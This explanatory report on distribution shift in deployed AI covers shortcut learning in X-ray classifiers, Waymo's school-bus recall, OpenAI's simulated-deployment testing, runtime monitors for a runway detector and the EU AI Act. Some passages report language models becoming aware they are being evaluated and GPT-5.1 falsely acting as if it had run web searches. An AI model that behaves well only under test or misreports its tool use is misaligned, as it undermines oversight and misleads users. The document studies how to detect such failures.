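| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, using only the hospital's name to rank patients | 0.861 |

A pneumonia classifier scored 0.931 on pooled X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on, Mount Sinai and NIH, and 0.815 on X-rays from a new hospital in Indiana. But it did no better within either of its own hospitals than it did in Indiana. The pooled score was high because 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of NIH's, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank most patients correctly. A network trained to identify the hospital did so for 99.95 percent of the NIH images. It could use the metal markers that technicians place beside patients, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

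Zech and colleagues then changed only how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data. With pneumonia in 5 percent of X-rays at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the imbalance encouraged the shortcut. The Indiana scores are imprecise, however, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

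There was no product to recall or revise. Balancing the hospitals in the experiment reduced reliance on the shortcut, but later models for detecting COVID-19 had the same general problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Training on images from a single region did not prevent the drop.

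In the pneumonia case, an evaluator could have found the failure without any new images by scoring each hospital separately. That requires a record of where each image came from, which may not be enough. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different makes of scanner, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart perfectly. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images and found that one department's were stored with inverted colours. Once someone suspects such a shortcut, they can also test for it with generated images that change only the scanner.

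### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses, then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and start the car moving again.

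The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. According to Michigan Public (2025), a media report prompted the regulator to open its investigation that month. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

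School districts kept recording violations. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) describes a letter in which the Austin school district counted five incidents in November after software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, because Waymo was still installing it for much of that month, but the unfinished installation cannot explain a later case.

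The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport-accident investigator, reports that a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. This failure differed from the one in the recall, and a correct fix to the software's yielding rule would not have prevented it.

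In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that most of the incidents happened after the fix. The Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total count is hidden and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

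The fix may have helped a lot even though most of the incidents came after it. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the two months before the fix and 20 in the year after it. About 63 percent would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 6 to 1.7. The fix may also have done very little. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't have the monthly counts or the number of buses the cars met. The evidence shows that the update did not end the violations, but not yet how much it reduced them.

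A test could have caught the original fault by running the new release through school-bus stops until the stop arm went back in. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed it. The software caused this shift, since the roads had not changed, and it would have been most useful to know that a change in prediction could affect the yielding rule. Catching the January failure would have required a test that included the remote workers and the images they saw. Without them, the software might well have passed, because it stopped and asked for help.

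### When the test is the unusual input

A language model, unlike an X-ray classifier, might behave better because it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental training run. The share of test samples in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0 percent in the early version to 20.6 percent in the late one. Safety training cannot explain the rise, because the run included none and used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities.

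This result comes from one run and counts only awareness that the model put into words. But such awareness is a serious problem for anyone who relies on behavioural tests, and OpenAI acknowledges in a post on its alignment blog that it has already influenced the results of some tests. If a model's good behaviour depends on a prompt looking like a test, the model is relying on a shortcut that fails under the shift to ordinary use. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not reveal this.

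One response is to build the test from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
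4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether each conversation was real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99 to 100 percent of conversations from conventional tests. The simulated conversations seem to lack most of the obvious clues that a conversation is an evaluation.

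Simulated deployments also gave useful forecasts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half between models, while a test made of difficult prompts was right for 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the method's average score was no better than that of assuming every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, although it did better in 11 of 20 categories.

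The method's main success was detecting "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The automated audit found this in simulated conversations, but only in a retrospective study, after OpenAI already knew about it. The method's worst prediction from simulation was for the same behaviour in GPT-5.4: 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software, and only a little from changes in what users asked.

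An ordinary test could have found calculator hacking by giving the model arithmetic problems and a browser, then checking its tool calls. But someone would have had to think of the behaviour before designing the test. Real conversations provide the situations where such failures occur without anyone having to anticipate them, although the audit still has to detect what went wrong.

The match between forecast and outcome is weaker evidence than it looks because the same AI grader produced both numbers. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, both rates will be half their true values, but the forecast will still look accurate. Williams and colleagues also used a version of the method that they had updated after GPT-5.4's release, though they fixed the predictions before they looked at the real rates.

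OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The main study also left out business customers, conversations with attachments, and traffic from outside developers and the coding agent Codex. Some of the most harmful failures could occur in that traffic, since an agent can delete files or send messages.

Simulating an agent is harder because its next step depends on what its tools return. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model with access to the original session and code imitated the tools. A judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but it covers only one company's programmers.

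Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. It gave fairly good estimates for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents. Outside evaluators could use WildChat to compare chatbots, but should not rely on it to judge an agent.

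### Why incident counts are not failure rates

People learn about many failures from complaints, news reports and official filings. The expected number of published incidents is

Σ_k N × e_k × f_k × r_k

where N is the number of inputs in use, e_k and f_k are again the exposure and failure rate for inputs of kind k, and r_k is the share of those failures that someone notices and publishes. The failure rate cannot be recovered from the total unless the other quantities are known.

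Uneven reporting can easily distort a comparison of failure counts. Suppose a system fails 100 times by day and 100 times at night, and people report half of the daytime failures and a twentieth of the nighttime ones. The reports would include 50 failures by day and 5 at night. Similarly, a company that searched its own logs carefully would look worse than a competitor with as many failures that did not.

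The reported counts of school-bus violations measure different things. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations in Austin, where cameras on the buses recorded them, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. Waymo's count of 12 covered only citations over about seven weeks that it linked to one fault. Neither the difference between the cities nor the gap between the districts' counts and Waymo's is therefore good evidence of how the cars perform. Any Atlanta violation before the August release must also have had a cause other than that fault.

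The number of safe encounters is just as uncertain. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief refers to "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and says the cars do better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. But human drivers meet far more buses. A fair comparison would count how often each group met a bus with its stop arm out, in the same places and with the same cameras.

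Failures that nobody notices cause the most trouble. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find misbehaviour from how users respond to a model. This should work well when users can see that an answer is wrong, but it will work less well when a model falsely claims to have searched the web, since a user who believes the claim has no reason to object. For the same reason, an absence of reports is weak evidence that a system is working properly. If users report 1 failure in 100, a system that fails 100 times still has a 37 percent chance of producing no reports.

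A confirmed incident is still good evidence that a failure can happen, and its details may reveal the cause, as they did for the yielding rule. Two independent sources can help estimate how many incidents are missing. If a company's logs contain 40 incidents, bus cameras recorded 30, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, although only 50 are known. This assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Dramatic incidents tend to appear in both, so the true total is probably higher.

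To estimate a failure rate, an operator has to check a random sample of uses, including those nobody complained about. For the robotaxis, this would mean reviewing a random sample of all encounters with stopped school buses and publishing how many the cars handled correctly. If reviewers found no violations in 3,000 independent encounters, the operator could claim a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,000 for the software and conditions in the sample. A later release could change that rate, as the one in August did.

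## Using the results to decide whether and where to deploy

An operator can get from test results to a decision about deployment in eight steps:

1. State the operational domain.
2. List the shifts that could plausibly occur in it or at its edges.
3. Estimate how often each one will occur.
4. Measure the failure rate under each.
5. Assign a harm to each kind of failure.
6. Compare the expected harm with a tolerable level set beforehand.
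7. If the harm is too high, or might be, choose a measure to reduce it.
8. Test the changed system again.

### A runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. This example takes its operational domain and failure rates from their paper, and the rest is hypothetical. An airline wants to show pilots the box that the network draws around the runway. The pilots would still fly the aircraft themselves.

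The operational domain requires a runway with distinctive markings, an aircraft inside a defined approach cone that starts 3 nautical miles out, a view of the whole runway, and clear daylight without fog or rain. Only 64 percent of the available training images were inside the cone, so the researchers removed the others. Their automatic check of the domain covers only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the images came without weather records. The airline would have to rely on pilots and forecasts to check the weather conditions.

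For the list of shifts, the researchers altered the test images in five ways, including fog and a blur like frosted glass. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway or placed the box too inaccurately. The network got 20.2 percent of the unaltered images wrong, 26.1 percent with medium fog and 38.6 percent with medium frosted blur.

They call such alterations relatively rare but give no frequencies. Suppose that forecasts miss some fog, so that it affects between 1 and 3 percent of images, and that nobody knows how often a camera lens frosts over. A wrong box in clear air costs 1 unit of harm, because pilots can see the runway and ignore the box. In fog it costs 10. With a frosted lens it costs 5, because the box may stay wrong for the whole approach. If f is the share of images with fog and u the share with a frosted lens, the expected harm per 1,000 images is

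H = 1,000 × [ (1 − f − u) × 0.202 × 1 + f × 0.261 × 10 + u × 0.386 × 5 ]

The airline has set a limit of 300 units of harm. Without frosted lenses, the harm is between 226 and 274 units, depending on how common fog is. Each percentage point of images with a frosted lens adds about 17 units, so the total reaches 300 when frosted lenses account for about 1.5 percent of images if fog is as common as the airline fears, or about 4.3 percent if fog is rarer.

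So the airline needs only good evidence that the frequency of frosted lenses is below 1.5 percent, not the exact figure. By the 3/n rule, inspecting the lens on about 200 randomly chosen approaches and finding no frost would be enough. The inspections have to cover the whole year, since 200 clear lenses in July would be weak evidence about January.

The failure rates are uncertain too, because all the test images are synthetic and software added the fog. If the network failed on 40 percent of images in real fog, the upper figure of 274 would rise to 316, which is above the limit even with no frosted lenses. A few hundred real images in fog would probably be more useful to the airline than thousands more synthetic ones.

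### Choosing a measure

Narrowing the domain is often the easiest measure. If pilots switch the display off whenever they see fog, the expected harm falls to 202 units, and frosted lenses could affect up to 5.7 percent of images before it reached 300. But the airline loses the display when the runway is hardest to see, and the calculation assumes pilots remember to switch it off.

Retraining can lower the error rate under one shift and raise it elsewhere. Suppose training on frosted images cuts the error rate on them from 38.6 to 25 percent but raises the rate on clear images from 20.2 to 21 percent. If 3 percent of images are foggy, retraining reduces the total harm only if frosted lenses account for more than about 1.1 percent of images. The airline should therefore collect data on how often lenses frost over before it pays for retraining. It should also repeat the full set of tests on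 the retrained network, because the error rate in fog may have changed.

Handing difficult cases to a person works if the person is alert, has time to act and can see what the system cannot. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. The person can also be wrong, as the remote worker was about the school bus in Austin.

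The operator should not deploy the system if no affordable measure brings the harm below the limit, or if the range of estimates extends well above the limit and the harm would be irreversible. But whatever people would use instead can also cause harm, so the operator should do the same calculation for it.

### Missed inputs and false alarms

An operator can also try to detect problems during use. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors. The first rejects images taken outside the approach cone. The second, an out-of-distribution detector, rejects images whose brightness, saturation, amount of edges or variety of pixel values is extreme compared with the training images. The third compares values inside the network with the values seen in correct detections.

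The table shows their results on the unaltered images. The first three columns are shares of all images, and the last follows from them.

| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
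| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together catch about half of the errors, but they reject 41 percent of all images to do it. Rejecting the same share at random would catch 41 percent of the errors. When an image passes all three monitors, the box is still wrong 17.7 percent of the time, so passing gives pilots little more reason to trust the box.

Whether a monitor is worth using depends on the harm h from an accepted wrong image and the cost c of losing a right one. If rejecting a wrong image costs nothing, a monitor is better than none when

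(share wrong and rejected) × h > (share right and rejected) × c

For the monitor of internal values, that means h has to be more than about 1.7 times c. If h is more than about 4.7 times c, the airline would do better to switch the network off than to use any combination of the three. In safety-critical systems, a missed error is usually far worse than that, so the figures support Dario and colleagues' conclusion that these monitors still reject too many good images for such systems.

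The out-of-distribution detector did better on some of the altered images. It rejected every image with medium defocus blur, and the network had got 42.1 percent of them wrong. In the heaviest fog it rejected 95 percent of images, though the network was right on about 70 percent of those. With medium frosted blur it rejected only 19 percent, and 41 percent of the images it accepted were wrong, so the airline could not rely on this detector when a lens was frosted.

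False alarms are a particular problem when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are unusual, and that a detector catches 95 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the ordinary ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. With a stricter threshold, it might flag only 1 percent of the ordinary images but catch only 70 percent of the unusual ones. It would then raise 99 false alarms but miss 30 unusual images instead of 5.

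Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that in safety-critical uses, a low rate of missed out-of-distribution inputs matters more than a high AUROC. They warn that too many false alarms slow a system and make operators distrust it. They recommend that developers specify in advance an acceptable false-alarm rate at a given catch rate.

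An unusual input is not necessarily dangerous. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under a black ceiling, but a detector of unusual inputs may still raise an alarm. A model can also fail on inputs that closely resemble its training data, which such a detector is not designed to flag.

The right response also depends on why an input is unusual. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the operational domain, and the car should not be driving in China. A rare European sign is inside the domain, so the developers need more examples of it.

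### Error rates and safety integrity levels

Lohn argues that developers of learned systems face a reliability problem even before their input data shifts. Many safety standards define levels, often called safety integrity levels, with approximate target failure rates. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 has four levels for functions a system performs only occasionally. The least demanding allows up to 1 failure in 10 uses, and the most demanding up to 1 in 10,000. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 failed on more than 1 image in 100, so they met only the least demanding level.

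Targets for systems that run continuously limit failures per hour. The loosest target in aviation is less than one failure in 1,000 hours, and Lohn calculates that a classifier processing ten images per second would need an accuracy of 99.999997 percent to meet it. The loosest automotive target is a thousand times stricter.

Newer systems still have this problem. The runway network's error rate of 20.2 percent per image is too high even for the lowest per-use level. The robot model in *RoboSeed* fails in 3.25 percent of ordinary simulated attempts, which meets only that level. Some narrow kinds of failure are much rarer. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator in about 35 of 100,000 replies, which would fit the third of the four levels, but this rate covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

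These comparisons are rough because the levels apply to a whole safety function, and an error on a single image may have no effect if the system compares successive images or combines a camera with radar. Lohn notes that the automotive standard lets two independent components of a lower level together meet the highest one. But independence is hard to show, as Butler and Finelli found with backup software. For example, a frosted lens degrades every successive image, so the errors are not independent.

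Narrowing the domain can also lower the required level. The automotive standard bases the level on severity, exposure and controllability. A possibly fatal failure that the driver can hardly control gets the highest level, D, if the driving situation is very common, but only level B if that situation has a low probability.

Lohn also claims that learned systems are less brittle than people say, because accuracy falls gradually as inputs move away from the training data. Lohn degraded 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, at ten levels each, and tested five networks on them. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though the shape of the decline varied. Many small patches reduced every network's accuracy more than one large patch covering the same total area.

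Dario and colleagues' results allow a partial check on a different task. The table shows the runway network's error rate at each severity level.

| Alteration | None | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 20.2% | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Brightness | 20.2% | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus blur | 20.2% | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
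| Noise | 20.2% | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

The decline is gradual in fog but steep with noise. Robot performance declined fairly steadily in *LIBERO-RIG* but collapsed in *LIBERO-Plus* when π0's camera moved. Failure is often gradual, as Lohn said, but an operator cannot assume that it will be under a shift nobody has tested.

This also complicates Lohn's proposal for a new kind of safety level. Certifiers would sort inputs into bands from "in-distribution" to "very far" out of distribution, estimate how often each band will occur, and set a required performance for each. Matching required performance to frequency is sensible, but using a single scale of distance is less so, since the runway network does worse with a little noise than in the heaviest fog. Separate scales for fog, noise and every other kind of shift would be more useful.

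### What the standards and the EU AI Act require

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm from a system that works as designed but cannot cope with a situation. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A list of tested shifts helps with the known scenarios, while searches of existing data and monitoring after release help find the unknown ones.

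The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and applies to any sector. It recommends that organisations document how far their results generalise beyond the conditions in which a system was developed, and show that the system can fail safely outside those conditions. They should also check that the remaining risk is within their tolerance, which they set themselves, and decide whether deployment should go ahead.

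Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to have a risk management system. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must also evaluate further risks using data collected after release, and adopt measures against the risks they identified. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, they must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. This prevents a provider from seeing a result of 274 units and then choosing a limit of 300.

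Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats ordinary failures and attacks separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attackers, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Performing well in fog therefore doesn't show that a system complies with paragraph 5. Providers must also state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but Article 15 sets no minimum. It doesn't mention distribution shift, though fog or a new scanner would reasonably count as part of the environment.

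These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. For products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

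The runway detector would come under aviation law instead. The 2026 regulation requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's requirements into account. Its preamble says that a system intended only to assist users has no safety function. The hypothetical airline might avoid the requirements by arguing that its display only assists pilots, even though a wrong box in fog could be dangerous.

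### Shifts missing from the list

The airline could pass every test on its list and still meet something nobody listed, such as temporary markings during building work. Critics can therefore object that the list creates false confidence. Checklists make this worse. For example, the checklist on Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page includes a question about whether a provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions", and a provider that had tested only in light fog could answer yes.

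Hodge and colleagues give a reason to take the objection seriously. Testing is unlikely to cover the many rare situations well, and the developers' description of what the system should do may be incomplete. For example, tests for the fault in Waymo's recall would not have caught the remote worker's mistake.

Even an incomplete list of shifts is worth writing, because an operator without one has the same gaps but cannot see them. With a list, a pilot or regulator can notice that building work is missing. This does not justify treating the missing shifts as harmless, since leaving a shift out of the calculation amounts to assuming that it never happens.

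An operator can instead add an allowance for conditions not yet seen. Suppose the airline sorts 2,000 randomly chosen approaches by condition and finds six conditions that appear exactly once. The chance that the next approach involves an unseen condition is then about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3 percent, by the standard Good–Turing estimate. If the network always fails in such conditions, at 10 units per failure, the allowance is about 29 units per 1,000 images. This raises the upper estimate from 274 to 304 units, which is above the limit. With the display off in fog, the total is about 231 units, so the airline could still use the display in clear weather, provided frosted lenses are rare enough.

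The allowance is crude because it depends on how finely the reviewers sort the conditions and does not cover a new airport that differs from those in the review. The airline can improve it by recording whether each failure in use occurred under a listed condition. If seven of the first ten failures came from unlisted conditions, the airline should put little weight on the tests the system passed and reconsider whether to keep using the system.
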